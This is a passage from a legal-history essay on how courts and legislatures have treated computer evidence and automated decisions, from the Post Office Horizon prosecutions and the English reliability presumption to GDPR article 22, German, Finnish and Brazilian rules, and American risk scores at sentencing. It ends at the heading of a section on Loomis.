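Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office, went into branches around the time of the repeal. Sub-postmasters, who run branches as self-employed agents, recorded their transactions on it, and the Post Office generally required them to cover any shortfall Horizon showed. The Post Office also investigated suspected theft and brought charges itself, because English law allows any person or organisation to start a private prosecution.

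Seema Misra took over the Post Office branch in West Byfleet, Surrey, in 2005. Horizon repeatedly showed cash shortfalls, and she signed accounts stating that the figures balanced. Auditors arrived in January 2008, and the Post Office charged her with false accounting and with stealing about £74,000. She admitted the false accounting but denied the theft, and went on trial at Guildford Crown Court in October 2010.

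Her defence was that the computer might be wrong. Her lawyers sought wider access to Fujitsu's data and error records, with little success. Her expert, Charles McLachlan, could therefore describe ways in which Horizon might have produced a false shortfall, but could not show that any of them had happened at West Byfleet. He did know of one bug, which had affected a branch in Falkirk. A Fujitsu engineer answered that the company had fixed it and that West Byfleet's records showed no sign of it. The prosecution presented Horizon as a robust system that thousands of branches relied on. The jury convicted her of theft, and she was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

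The Law Commission had predicted that very little evidence would be enough to rebut the presumption in a case like Misra's. She had an expert, a known bug and a plausible theory, but she was still convicted. In 2013 a barrister advising the Post Office concluded that the same engineer had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. In December 2019, at the end of a civil claim by more than 500 sub-postmasters, Mr Justice Fraser found that software errors could have caused apparent shortfalls in branch accounts. The Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction and those of 38 others in April 2021.

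Counts of the prosecutions vary. *UK Government Seeks Expert Views On Computer Evidence* (Biles, 2025) gives more than 700, the figure usually quoted for cases that the Post Office brought itself. *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* (Dillon) gives over 900, in line with totals that include other prosecutors, such as the Crown Prosecution Service. By early 2024 the courts had overturned only about a hundred convictions. Parliament then passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024, which quashed the rest in England, Wales and Northern Ireland as a class, except in cases that the Court of Appeal had already decided. The Act covered offences such as theft and false accounting that people working in branches with Horizon had allegedly committed between September 1996 and the end of 2018. Scotland passed its own law, and neither Act changed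 the presumption.

### Did the presumption cause the scandal?

Mason writes that the presumption "has been the cause of widespread injustice", because sub-postmasters could not see the effects of Horizon's bugs or produce the evidence they needed to rebut it. The dates fit his account, since almost every Horizon prosecution took place after the repeal.

But it isn't clear that section 69 would have stopped them. In Misra's trial the Post Office called a witness to say that the system worked, rather than relying on the presumption alone. Long after the repeal, Fujitsu employees kept signing statements with a standard paragraph saying that the computer had been operating properly at all material times, or that any fault had not affected the information. This is nearly the wording of section 69. A court applying the old test as the House of Lords had read it in *Shephard* could well have accepted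 that paragraph as sufficient.

Before Horizon, the Post Office supplied some branches with a program called Capture from 1992 to 1999, while section 69 was in force. Lord Beamish, who has campaigned for the people convicted, told the House of Lords in March 2026 that Capture had relied on corrupted floppy disks and that "the program was wrong". *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, quotes him as saying that there were fewer than 30 such cases and that the first was going to the Court of Appeal, with the Post Office opposing it. If these convictions turn out to be unsafe, people suffered the same kind of injustice despite the safeguard in section 69. They may not be a fair test of that safeguard, though, because the prosecution doesn't have to prove anything about the computer when a defendant pleads guilty.

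The Court of Appeal's 2021 judgment puts most of the blame on the Post Office. The judges found that the Post Office knew of serious doubts about Horizon, failed to investigate them, and withheld material that defendants should have received. It treated a shortfall on the system as a certain loss and behaved as though the accused had to prove otherwise. Private prosecution made this easier because the Post Office, which claimed to have lost the money, also investigated the loss, decided whether to charge and controlled what the defence saw. It also had a commercial interest in defending its accounts. When the government opened its review in 2025, it said that ending the presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court, according to National Technology News' *UK government to examine the presumption that computer evidence is always correct*.

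Even so, the presumption affects what a party gains by withholding evidence. When the defendant has to find the fault, a prosecutor can win by withholding the error logs. If the prosecutor had to prove reliability, and judges took that duty seriously, missing logs would weaken the prosecution's case. The presumption also affected people who never had a trial. Many sub-postmasters pleaded guilty to false accounting, often in the hope of avoiding a theft conviction, and their lawyers had to take into account that they could not prove a fault. The presumption therefore probably made the injustice larger and harder to correct, but given how little section 69 had come to require, it is too strong to say that the presumption made the scandal possible.

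### The 2025 call for evidence

The government at first left the presumption alone. In May 2022, more than a year after the Court of Appeal's judgment, the justice minister James Cartlidge said in a written answer that the government had no plans to review the presumption because it "has wide application and is rebuttable" (Parallel Parliament, *Admissibility of Evidence*, 2022). The Horizon cases had already shown that computer errors are not always easy to see and that the right to rebut the presumption could fail in practice.

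A new government ran a call for evidence from 21 January to 15 April 2025. The Ministry of Justice summed up the existing presumption as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise. It asked whether the presumption was fit for purpose, how hard it was to rebut, and what should replace it.

The ministry proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates. This would include accounting systems such as Horizon, automated fraud or plagiarism detection, and reports generated automatically from what people enter into devices, such as the handheld ones hospitals use to record contact with patients. It would exclude evidence that a device "merely captured or recorded", including text messages, emails, photographs, reports extracted from mobile phones and breathalyser readouts. Breathalyser readouts fit badly in this second group, because the machine calculates a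 number from a breath sample rather than recording one that already exists. The ministry may have excluded them for a practical reason, since it noted that computer evidence is common in driving offences, which courts handle in very large numbers. It also asked respondents to consider how any change would affect the "effective functioning" of criminal justice.

Respondents disagreed about what should come next:

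- Mason proposed keeping the presumption only for instruments that courts already recognise as trustworthy. His submission, *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), would therefore leave most software outside it.
- A group of academic researchers, PROBabLE Futures (2025), called both section 69 and the presumption outdated and proposed new terms and a hierarchy of types of evidence. As the PROBabLE Futures abstract explains, police and prosecutors increasingly use systems whose outputs are probabilities, such as tools that identify suspects from biometric data. Like the risk score for the two invented districts, such a system can be "operating properly" and still be wrong.
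- Christie and Alistair Kelman submitted a very short amendment to the law. In Kelman's *Recommendations to government*, he describes it as self-funding, so that it would not strain public finances.
- The Law Society, which represents solicitors, suggested a system of assurances about software.

An earlier proposal deals most directly with the problem of access. In 2021 the barrister Paul Marshall and eight co-authors, including Mason and Christie, recommended that a party relying on a computer should first hand over basic records, such as its list of known bugs and evidence that it manages errors and changes competently. Only a party that could not do so would have to prove that the system was reliable. A well-run business should have these documents anyway, so the cost in an ordinary case would be modest.

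### Parliament's attempts to change the rule

Members of the House of Lords tried to change the law without waiting for the ministry's conclusions. Baroness Kidron had already tried to overturn the presumption, for civil as well as criminal cases, through a bill that mainly concerned data protection (Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*). In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed to bring back section 69 by amending the Victims and Courts Bill. She argued that Parliament had repealed the section long before people understood what digital technology could do and how it could fail (Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The law reform charity JUSTICE supported her in *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), citing Horizon and the prospect of AI-generated material and deepfakes in criminal trials.

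The justice minister, Baroness Levitt, conceded that the presumption "can create an enormous obstacle for defendants", but she objected to the amendment's breadth (Parallel Parliament, *All 5 Baroness Levitt contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*). Courts see text messages, medical records and printouts from the vehicle licensing agency every day, she said, and having to prove that each computer was working could bring them "to a standstill". She saw a stronger case for a rule limited to convictions that rest solely or mainly on computer evidence.

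Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment and in March proposed another, which would have required proof only where someone had reason to dispute the record.

| Rule | Party relying on the computer record | Party opposing it |
|---|---|---|
| Section 69, until 2000 | Must show in every case that the computer worked properly | Need do nothing first |
| Presumption, since 2000 | Need show nothing unless there is evidence of a fault | Must produce evidence of a fault |
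| March 2026 amendment | Must satisfy the court that the record is reliable if it is open to reasonable challenge | Must challenge the record |

This answers most of Levitt's objection, since hardly anyone disputes the wording of a text message. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Arbuthnot, another long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, read from a letter in which Levitt herself had told him that France requires digital evidence to be shown to be reliable and unaltered, that German systems must meet formal test protocols, and that India has a strict statutory process for authentication. He observed that criminal courts in those countries had continued to function. Kidron asked how a defendant would challenge a system without proper access to it, a question the amendment left to future rules of court.

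After a meeting with Levitt, Arbuthnot believed that she meant to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run cases, rather than through legislation. He was willing to give her the benefit of the doubt, but pointed out that this would leave in place "the absurdity" that the law holds computer evidence to be reliable. Such rules could make prosecutors disclose more about their systems, which might have helped Misra more than section 69 would have. They would not cover civil claims, which the Post Office also used to pursue sub-postmasters for money. Chakrabarti withdrew the second amendment too.

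The bill became law without either clause, as the Victims and Courts Act 2026, which UK Parliament (2026) lists under 8 May. In February another minister, Lord Stockwood, had said that work was under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion", according to GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*. In July the government published its plans for the rules on what prosecutors must disclose, in the Home Office's *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026), but it was responding to separate reviews. In December 2026 the presumption is still the law, and the Ministry of Justice still promises on its page to publish a summary of the responses "in due course", some twenty months after the call for evidence closed.

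## Limits on decisions made solely by machine, 1978 to 2025

French officials treated the belief that computers seldom go wrong as a risk some twenty years before England's Law Commission relied on it. In November 1974 the French government asked a commission to study what computing might do to privacy and civil liberties. The *Rapport Tricot* (1975), the commission's report, begins its list of risks with the common remark that the computer does not make mistakes, and calls this reputation worrying.

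The commission partly agreed with the remark. It expected malfunctions to be very rare and thought detection systems should catch them, which is close to what Tapper later told English lawyers. But it recognized that data can be wrong in many other ways, and that a program can follow valid logic to an inaccurate, slanted or unjust conclusion. It wrote that the computer would have no capacity for astonishment at such a result. People would still treat the result as authoritative because of the machine's reputation, and whoever had used the machine would usually have an interest in invoking that authority. An official can therefore benefit from the computer's reputation without believing it is deserved.

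The commission thought computing could relieve people of repetitive work and help make taxation fairer. It wanted officials to use the computer to prepare a decision and then exercise their own judgment. It considered relying entirely on the computer to assess human situations an abdication. It allowed one exception, in parentheses, for decisions that have to be automatic anyway. German lawmakers later based a general rule on a very similar exception.

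### The French law of 1978

The Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977) sets out the final text, which Parliament adopted on 21 December 1977 and which became law on 6 January 1978. Under the first sentence of Article 2, no court decision that involves assessing human conduct may be based on automated processing that defines the person's profile or personality. Under the second, such processing may not be the *sole* basis for a decision by a public authority or private body.

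Under this law, a housing office could refuse an applicant based on a computerised profile and an interview. On a natural reading, however, a judge could not use such a profile in sentencing, even as one factor among several. Article 3 gave everyone the right to know and contest the data and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

Enforcing a ban on sole reliance requires finding out how much thought a person gave to the machine's output, and written reasons may not reveal that. The rule for courts avoids this inquiry by banning any reliance. But it also means a judge must do without a statistical profile even where it would predict better than the judge, as formulas often did in the studies Meehl collected.

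A paper before the Sénat in the same session gave a reason besides distrust of the machine's authority. It warned that computing alone could give a stereotyped image of a person, contrary to what that person was really like. This objection to profiles would hold even if nobody thought computers objective. Distrust of the machine's authority recurs in the writing of CNIL, the data protection authority that the 1978 law created. CNIL's *6e rapport annuel* (1985) describes science as a new and formidable power, sustained by the inference that something is true because it is scientific, mathematical and automatic.

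The *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique et aux libertés* (Sénat, 1977), as adopted by the Senate at first reading, already barred courts from basing a decision on an automated personality assessment, and the rule has lasted. In April 2018, when the National Assembly was revising the law, one of its committees adopted the deputy Forteza's *Amendement No CL104* (2018), which again barred courts from basing a decision on such an assessment and barred others only from relying on one alone.

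### The European Commission's warning of 1992

The first proposal for a European data protection law, in the European Commission's *Commission Communication on the protection of individuals* (1990), kept only the second half of the French rule. The draft, quoted in *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000), a close study of the resulting provision, would have given people a right not to be subject to administrative or private decisions that assessed their conduct solely on the basis of an automated profile. The Commission reasoned that an institution that judged someone by a "data shadow" alone would deprive that person of any influence over the outcome.

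In 1992 the Commission amended the proposal and gave a second reason. It wrote that the machine's result has an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. The Commission was trying to guard against a belief in machine objectivity, which drafting records seldom mention so directly.

The Commission was describing automation bias, which arises only in assisted decisions, when a person gives a machine's output too much weight. Yet the draft article covered only adverse decisions that rested "solely" on automatic processing. The explanation partly closes this gap by treating "strict application by the user" of a system's results as what the article prohibits. Its example is an employer who rejects a job-seeker only because of a score in a computerised psychological test. On this view, a manager who reads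 every score and always follows it is making solely automated decisions. The Commission added that the share of human judgment should be proportional to the danger to the individual.

The Commission did not want to require human review of every automatic refusal. The article would not have covered a cash machine that declines a withdrawal because the customer has reached a credit limit, since the machine applies no personality profile. A lender could approve loans automatically, but after a negative score it might have to postpone its answer until someone had made a "flesh-and-blood" study of the case. The European Parliament had suggested allowing automated decisions whenever the person consented. The Commission refused, arguing that a job-seeker is in no position to withhold consent from an employer.

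The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 95/46/EC* (1995), required each member state to grant people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. This right, set out in article 15, covered decisions that affected a person legally or significantly and were based solely on automated processing that evaluated personal aspects such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. There were two main exceptions. Such decisions were allowed when making or carrying out a contract, if the person got what they had asked for or had safeguards such as a chance to put their point of view. They were also allowed if a law authorised them and protected the person's interests.

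Bygrave compared article 15 to a house of cards because the right did not apply if any one of its conditions failed. It was also unclear whether people had to invoke the right. Norway's law left it to the individual to do so, while Belgium's prohibited such decisions outright. Even after a successful objection, the organisation only had to review its criteria critically and could then keep them.

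### Article 22 of the GDPR, step by step

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the Directive in May 2018. Its article 22, which Britain and the EU have both since reopened, keeps the structure of article 15 but applies directly in every member state. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, reproduces the text and splits its trigger into three conditions:

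1. There is a decision about a person.
2. The decision rests solely on automated processing, a term that includes profiling.
3. It has legal effects for the person or affects them "similarly significantly".

Recital 71, a passage in the preamble that courts use to interpret the article, gives the examples of automatically refusing an online credit application and recruiting online without any human intervention. Automatically reordering a shop's search results for a customer would normally not meet the third condition.

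If all three conditions hold, the organisation may not take the decision unless one of three exceptions applies. Each exception comes with safeguards.

| Exception | Minimum safeguards |
|---|---|
| The decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation | The person can obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision |
| EU or national law authorises the decision | That law must itself lay down suitable safeguards |
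| The person has given explicit consent | The same as for a contract |

Decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, also require explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

The first exception applies only when automation is necessary for the contract, not merely convenient for the lender. The Commission had rejected the third exception in 1992. The safeguards mostly provide a remedy after the decision. Applicants get human review only if they know that a program refused them and ask for a person to review the decision, and even then the reviewer may look only at the program's answer.

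EU law also addresses how automated decisions are calculated. Recital 71 says organisations should use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures, minimise errors and prevent discriminatory effects. Germany's data protection act is stricter about credit scores. Under section 31, a business may use a score to decide on a contract only if a scientifically recognised statistical method shows that the data are relevant to the prediction. Regulation B lets creditors consider age if they have similar proof, but in Europe such proof is one of several duties.

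### The person who only signs

Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A bank whose software refuses loans can therefore employ a clerk to confirm each refusal, and then argue that a person made the decision. If the argument succeeds, neither the prohibition nor the right to obtain human intervention applies.

Bygrave saw this problem in the 1995 wording. Read strictly, "solely" would cover no decision, because people write every program. He therefore proposed a relative reading, under which a decision is solely automated if nobody actively exercises real influence on its outcome, even when the paperwork attributes it to a named official. In 2014 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, urged that human intervention be real and not merely formal, according to a parliamentary question in the Assemblée nationale. The EU's data protection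 authorities adopted a similar test in guidelines finalised in 2018. Under the guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid article 22 through token human involvement, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

This test is sensible but hard for an outsider to apply. Suppose a clerk confirms all 500 refusals that reach her in a month. She may have read none of the files, or read every one and found the software right each time. The applicant gets the same letter in either case. Even a clerk who studies every file may be swayed by the score in front of her, and so meet the legal test while still showing the bias that the Commission described in 1992. The same boundary reappears in the EU's AI Act of 2024.

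### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells lenders information on people's creditworthiness. It calculates a person's score by placing them in a group with similar characteristics and assuming they will behave as that group has. After receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court papers call OQ. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong.

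SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. Those customers generally could not explain a score they had not calculated, so OQ could not get a full explanation from anyone.

The state data protection authority rejected her complaint in 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which put the question to the CJEU. This was the CJEU's first opportunity to interpret article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). In December 2023 the CJEU ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender who receives it "draws strongly" on it.

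On the first condition, the EU court found the word "decision" broad enough to include the result of a calculation. On the second, nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. On the third, significant effects, the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's application in almost all cases. The EU court also saw a risk of circumvention if the score were treated as only a preparatory step. The scoring company would then escape article 22, and the lender would not have the information that the person was entitled to.

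It also answered Bygrave's question about whether people must invoke the right. Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody objects.

The ruling makes it harder for a bank to avoid the limits on automated decisions by having an employee nominally make them, because the test is how far the outcome depended on the score. The bank's reason for following the score is irrelevant to that test. Its staff may think the score is objective, or they may find that following it takes less work than reading files.

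The ruling left some of the gap open. A score that settles almost every application is a clear case, but the court did not say whether a bank that turns away 70% of low scorers also "draws strongly" on the score. The court's argument about circumvention also relied on three parties being involved. If a bank calculates its own score and its own employee signs the refusal, the bank has all the information, and the question is again whether the employee had any real influence. The court did not abolish credit scoring, but left the judges in Wiesbaden to decide whether section 31 of the German act authorised SCHUFA's activity, which they seriously doubted.

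### Dun & Bradstreet: what counts as an explanation

The Court of Justice addressed secrecy in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. She invoked article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions.

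The court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a form she can understand. The company does not have to disclose the algorithm, and disclosing it would not be enough, because most people cannot make use of a complex formula. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs her interest in the information against the company's interest in secrecy. National law may not set a general rule that the trade secret prevails.

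Such a statement helps customers find some errors more than others. If a customer learns that she would have got the contract with a shorter list of past addresses, she can check whether the company has confused her with someone else. She still can't tell whether addresses predict repayment, because only the company or a regulator can examine other customers' data.

The GDPR's guarantee of information about a system's logic, one form of the right to an explanation, also depends on article 22's definition. It applies where a decision is solely automated, so a lender that shows its clerk had real influence on the decision may have to tell the customer much less.

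### Germany allows decisions without an official

The second exception in article 22 lets a legislature authorise automated decisions, and Germany had already prepared to use it. An act of July 2016 to modernise tax procedure also added section 35a to the general Administrative Procedure Act, effective January 2017. The section lets an authority issue a decision entirely by automatic means if another law permits this for the type of case and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment.

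German lawyers distinguish discretion from a margin of assessment. An official has discretion over the legal consequence when, for example, the law says that an authority *may* order the demolition of an illegal building. The official then has to choose whether to do so. An official has a margin of assessment when applying a legal term to the facts in the few areas where courts will not substitute their own view, such as marking examinations. Where neither exists, the law allows only one correct result on the facts, and German courts can check whether the authority reached it.

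The line therefore protects less than it may seem to. German statutes contain many open terms, such as the "reliability" a person needs to run certain businesses. Courts generally review in full how these terms are applied, so in legal theory there is one right answer and no margin of assessment. Yet someone still has to judge whether two unpaid tax bills and an old conviction make a shopkeeper unreliable. The wording of section 35a would not rule out automating that judgment, provided a specific law permitted it.

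Another provision from the same reform, in section 24 of the Act, requires an authority that uses automatic means to consider relevant facts that a person reports and that the automatic procedure would not detect. For example, if an applicant reports that their business burned down and the form has no box for this, the authority must still consider it.

Section 155 of the tax code allows tax offices to issue assessments entirely by machine unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case. Taxpayers can create such a reason by filling in a free-text field on the return meant for information that needs a person's attention. They can also object to an assessment within a month at no charge.

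For everyone else, a risk filter decides whether an official sees the return. Section 88 permits tax authorities to use automated systems to judge where further inquiry is needed, and sets four minimum conditions:

- The system must select enough cases at random for officials to examine in full.
- Officials must examine the cases that the system singles out.
- Officials must be able to select other cases themselves.
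- The authorities must regularly check whether the system achieves its purpose.

Random selection deters fraud and also reveals errors that the filter has no rule to detect. In a hypothetical case, a filter passes 92,000 of 100,000 returns. Officials examine a random 1% of those, or 920, and find such errors in 46. They can infer that about 4,600 of the unexamined returns also contain one. They would not learn this by reading only the flagged returns, however carefully. German tax law therefore provides some protection against systematic errors that a reviewer of single files misses.

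The filter nonetheless complicates the claim that tax assessment leaves no room for judgment. The amount due may follow strictly from the facts, but someone has to decide how thoroughly to investigate them. Section 88 tells authorities to determine the type and extent of their inquiries according to the circumstances of each case. When the filter passes a return, no official makes that decision. The filter's designers have had to decide which discrepancies are worth an official's time. The public cannot examine their choices, because the tax code bars publication of the details where this could endanger uniform and lawful taxation. If taxpayers knew, for example, that the filter ignored deductions below €500, they could claim €499.

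The statute justifies the filter by referring to uniform and lawful assessment, which is an appeal to consistency rather than to the neutrality of machines. It also directs authorities to consider economy. A tax office that cannot read every return must choose which to read, and officials choosing by instinct would probably be less consistent than the filter.

### Finland makes an authority answer for its rules

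Finland's tax administration was automating decisions on a large scale before the country had a law on the practice. In November 2019, the deputy parliamentary ombudsman found that the administration lacked an adequate legal basis for doing so. Parliament's constitutional law committee had raised similar concerns, including about accountability. Finnish officials are personally accountable for their decisions, and it was unclear who would be accountable for decisions made by a program.

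The amendments that took effect in May 2023 allow an authority to decide a matter automatically if it has assessed beforehand that nothing in the matter requires case-by-case consideration. If part of a matter does require it, an official can handle that part and leave the rest to the system. The system must apply rules that people have drawn up in advance on the basis of the law, which leaves little room for a system that derives its own rules from past decisions.

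Before using the system, the authority must formally decide to use it, document its rules and name those responsible for it. It must tell the person concerned that the decision was automatic and normally offer a free way to request a correction, which a human must handle. The authority does not have to offer this when it grants everything the person asked for. Similarly, the Commission was willing in 1992 to accept automatic approval of loans.

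Germany draws the line according to the kind of power a statute confers. Finland instead asks authorities to look at the cases themselves, which is a better guide to whether a person is needed, because a rule with no discretion on paper may still produce situations nobody expected. But this also lets an authority that wants to save staff time judge whether its own cases are simple. Courts and the ombudsman can check that judgment against the rules, which the authority must document.

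### Turning a rule into code

Both countries assume that some decisions are mechanical enough to need no person. This is plausible for many decisions. Multiplying a benefit rate by the number of children in a household takes no judgment, and a program will make fewer mistakes at it than a tired clerk. Bygrave, in *Machine Learning, Cognitive Sovereignty and Data Protection Rights*, observes that systems for calculating welfare benefits often apply fixed statutory rules and have no use for machine learning, which needs some latitude. He also argues that the logic of an automated system embodies its makers' values.

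A 2013 experiment tested how much latitude a fixed rule leaves to a programmer. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, Shay, Hartzog and colleagues gave 52 programmers the speed limits and a car's recorded speed over an hour-long commute, and asked each to write a program that issued tickets. Although a speed limit is about as simple as a rule can be, the programs ranged from issuing no tickets to issuing one for every sensor reading above the limit. The programmers had to decide whether a brief excess counted, and whether ten minutes of speeding was one offence or hundreds. A subgroup that worked from a legally reviewed specification produced more similar results, but some differences remained.

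The programmers had no legal training, which probably exaggerated the spread. Courts can also disagree about a fixed rule, as they did over Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit. A computer calculates it each month from the claimant's earnings. Some employers pay early when payday falls on a weekend, so a claimant could receive two salaries in one assessment period and none in the next. The system treated her income as having doubled, and the next month's payment did not fully make up for the benefit she lost.

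In 2019 the High Court ruled for four mothers in this position, holding that the department had misread its own regulations. In *Johnson* (2020) the Court of Appeal held that the department had read them correctly but had acted irrationally in failing to provide for these cases. The regulations gave officials no discretion over the calculation. Even so, the program used one of two readings that senior judges found defensible, and applied it to every claimant whose payday moved.

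A thousand officials would also have had to interpret the regulations, probably in different ways and without leaving a record, so none of this makes human application superior. Coding the rule makes the interpretation uniform and lets a correction reach everyone at once. It also moves the judgment from the official who handles a case to the people who write the specification before any case arrives. An official reviewing one file may find that the program followed its instructions perfectly, so an appeal helps only if whoever hears it can question the instructions. Finland's documentation rules make it easier to question them. The no-discretion test in section 35a doesn't address such questions, because it treats the meaning of the rule as already settled.

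### Brazil removes the natural person

Brazil's general data protection law of August 2018 resembled the GDPR in many respects but was more direct about human review. Article 20 gave people the right to request a review "by a natural person" of decisions taken solely by automated processing that affected their interests, including decisions that defined their consumer or credit profile. The law did not prohibit automated decisions, so a company could make all its decisions by machine as long as a person reviewed them on request.

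The law lost this promise before its main provisions came into force. In December 2018 President Michel Temer issued a provisional measure, a decree that takes effect at once but lapses unless Congress approves it. The measure deleted the words "by a natural person" and left a right to an unspecified kind of review. When Congress turned the measure into a statute in 2019, it restored the requirement for human review in a new paragraph. The national data protection authority would have regulated this duty, taking account of an organisation's nature and size and the volume of data it processed.

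President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed that paragraph in July 2019. In his message to Congress, he said that requiring human review of every solely automated decision would make the business models of many companies unworkable, especially start-ups. He said it would also interfere with credit risk analysis, reduce the supply of consumer credit and affect its price, with consequences for inflation and monetary policy. Congress did not override the veto.

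These arguments are about cost. The government does not claim in the message that algorithms are neutral, or even that they predict repayment better than people do. The interest of lenders and start-ups in avoiding the expense is enough to explain the veto. One could suspect that the government also trusted the machines, since it might have counted the harm to those refused if it had thought automated refusals were often wrong, but the message contains no evidence of this.

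The message also overstated the cost argument. The right applied only when someone requested a review, and the paragraph let the authority relieve small companies of the burden, which could have addressed the concern about start-ups. The message gave no estimate of how many people would request a review or what each one would cost. The argument was stronger for large lenders with millions of automated refusals, because they could need a sizeable staff even if only a small share of the people they refused requested a review.

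Brazilians can still request a review under article 20, but the review may be carried out by a second program or by the one that made the decision. Rerunning the same program can correct an error caused by wrong data if the person has been able to supply the right data. If the rule is at fault, the result will be the same. The law still requires companies to explain their criteria on request, subject to trade secrets. If a company withholds information on those grounds, the data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination.

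## American courts accept risk scores as advice, 2010 to 2020

In American sentencing, a judge hears the case and announces the sentence, so a person was always involved in the decision. Brazil's lawmakers, by contrast, argued over whether a person had to look at an automated decision at all. Risk scores entered American courtrooms as aids to the judge, and the legal dispute was about how far they could influence the judge.

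### The case that professional bodies made

State judges' organisations promoted the scores. A 2007 resolution by the Conference of Chief Justices, *In Support of Sentencing Practices that Promote Public Safety and Reduce Recidivism*, described validated risk and needs tools as "critical in reducing recidivism" (reoffending). Besides producing a risk score, such tools assess needs, which are problems that treatment might change, such as addiction.

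The National Center for State Courts, which does research for the state judiciaries, gave fuller guidance. In *Using Offender Risk and Needs Assessment Information at Sentencing*, Casey, Warren and Elek (2011) wrote that "standardized objective assessment instruments" improve decisions because people may use information inconsistently, ignore how common reoffending is, or give weight to facts that predict nothing. Here "objective" means consistent and accurate, not free of value choices or fair between groups.

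Casey and colleagues also had a reason for using risk scores that didn't depend on believing they were objective. They cited research on more than 13,000 offenders in 53 community treatment facilities, where most programmes were associated with less reoffending among high-risk people and more among low-risk people. In one programme, reoffending was 32% lower than in a comparison group for high-risk offenders but 29% higher for low-risk offenders, probably because they had lost touch with work and family and met more committed criminals. If that is right, courts need a way to tell high-risk and low-risk offenders apart. Cost was another reason, and the guidance quotes a Missouri chief justice who wanted courts to choose the "cheapest and most effective rehabilitation" for each offender.

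The same guidance told judges not to use the scores to set the severity of a punishment, and never to let a score settle whether someone could live safely under supervision in the community. It also said judges needed training, partly so that they would not read "high risk" as "send to prison". The Conference of Chief Justices endorsed these principles in August 2011. Its resolution, *In Support of the Guiding Principles on Using Risk and Needs Assessment* (2011), calls the assessment information "validated and reliable" and does not use the word "objective".

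The most successful bail tool was the Public Safety Assessment, which the private Laura and John Arnold Foundation launched in 2013. It uses nine factors about a person's age and criminal history, and its algorithm is public, according to the research institute RTI International. Staff can fill it in from court records without interviewing anyone, so it comes close to mechanical objectivity. The foundation's *Arnold Foundation Seeks Partners for Expansion of Risk Assessment, Field-Shaping Research Agenda* (2018) also presented the tool as a remedy for a system that jails people because they are poor, and reported that more than 600 jurisdictions had enquired about it. A score could well be fairer to poor defendants than cash bail is and still make more mistakes about one racial group than another.

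### Malenchik: a supplement to the judge's own view

The limits in the 2011 guidance drew heavily on a 2010 Indiana case. Anthony Malenchik, a 20-year-old with a long record, had pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and admitted to being a habitual offender. The probation department scored him 41 on the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), in the "High Risk/Needs" category. The trial judge mentioned this score twice before sentencing him to six years, two of them suspended. The transcript lacks punctuation at a crucial point, so the appeals court could not tell whether the judge had called the risk of reoffending "quite high" because of the score.

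In *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana*, Dickson (2010) wrote for a unanimous state supreme court that judges may, and "if possible should", consider risk scores. A score could help a judge decide whether to suspend part of a sentence, what conditions to attach to probation, and what treatment to order. It could not count as an aggravating or mitigating circumstance or determine the total length of the sentence.

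Dickson's opinion quotes a federal probation journal's claim that "objective actuarial risk/needs instruments" predict better than officers' clinical judgment. Meehl reached the same conclusion, but Dickson's own account of the LSI-R shows that "objective" describes it poorly. The officer who completes it copies some facts from the file, such as past convictions, but also makes what Dickson calls "subjective evaluations" of the person's friends, family life, leisure and attitudes. Many questions ask the officer to choose between grades such as "some room for improvement" and "need for improvement", and these opinions are then added mechanically into the score.

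The Indiana court accepted that the scores predicted well but refused to let them determine a punishment. One of Dickson's reasons for limiting them was that the officer's ratings might not match what the judge would find on the evidence. He also repeated his court's earlier disapproval of any effort to make a sentence "result from some algorithm".

Malenchik argued that family trouble and poverty should not count at sentencing. Dickson answered that Indiana law already required every presentence report to describe a person's family situation and economic status. That is a fair answer to the claim that judges must not know such things, but a weaker one to the worry that a score makes them hard to see. A judge can ignore a report's statement that a man is poor, but can't subtract the points that poverty added to a score of 41.

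### Loomis: three objections to a secret formula

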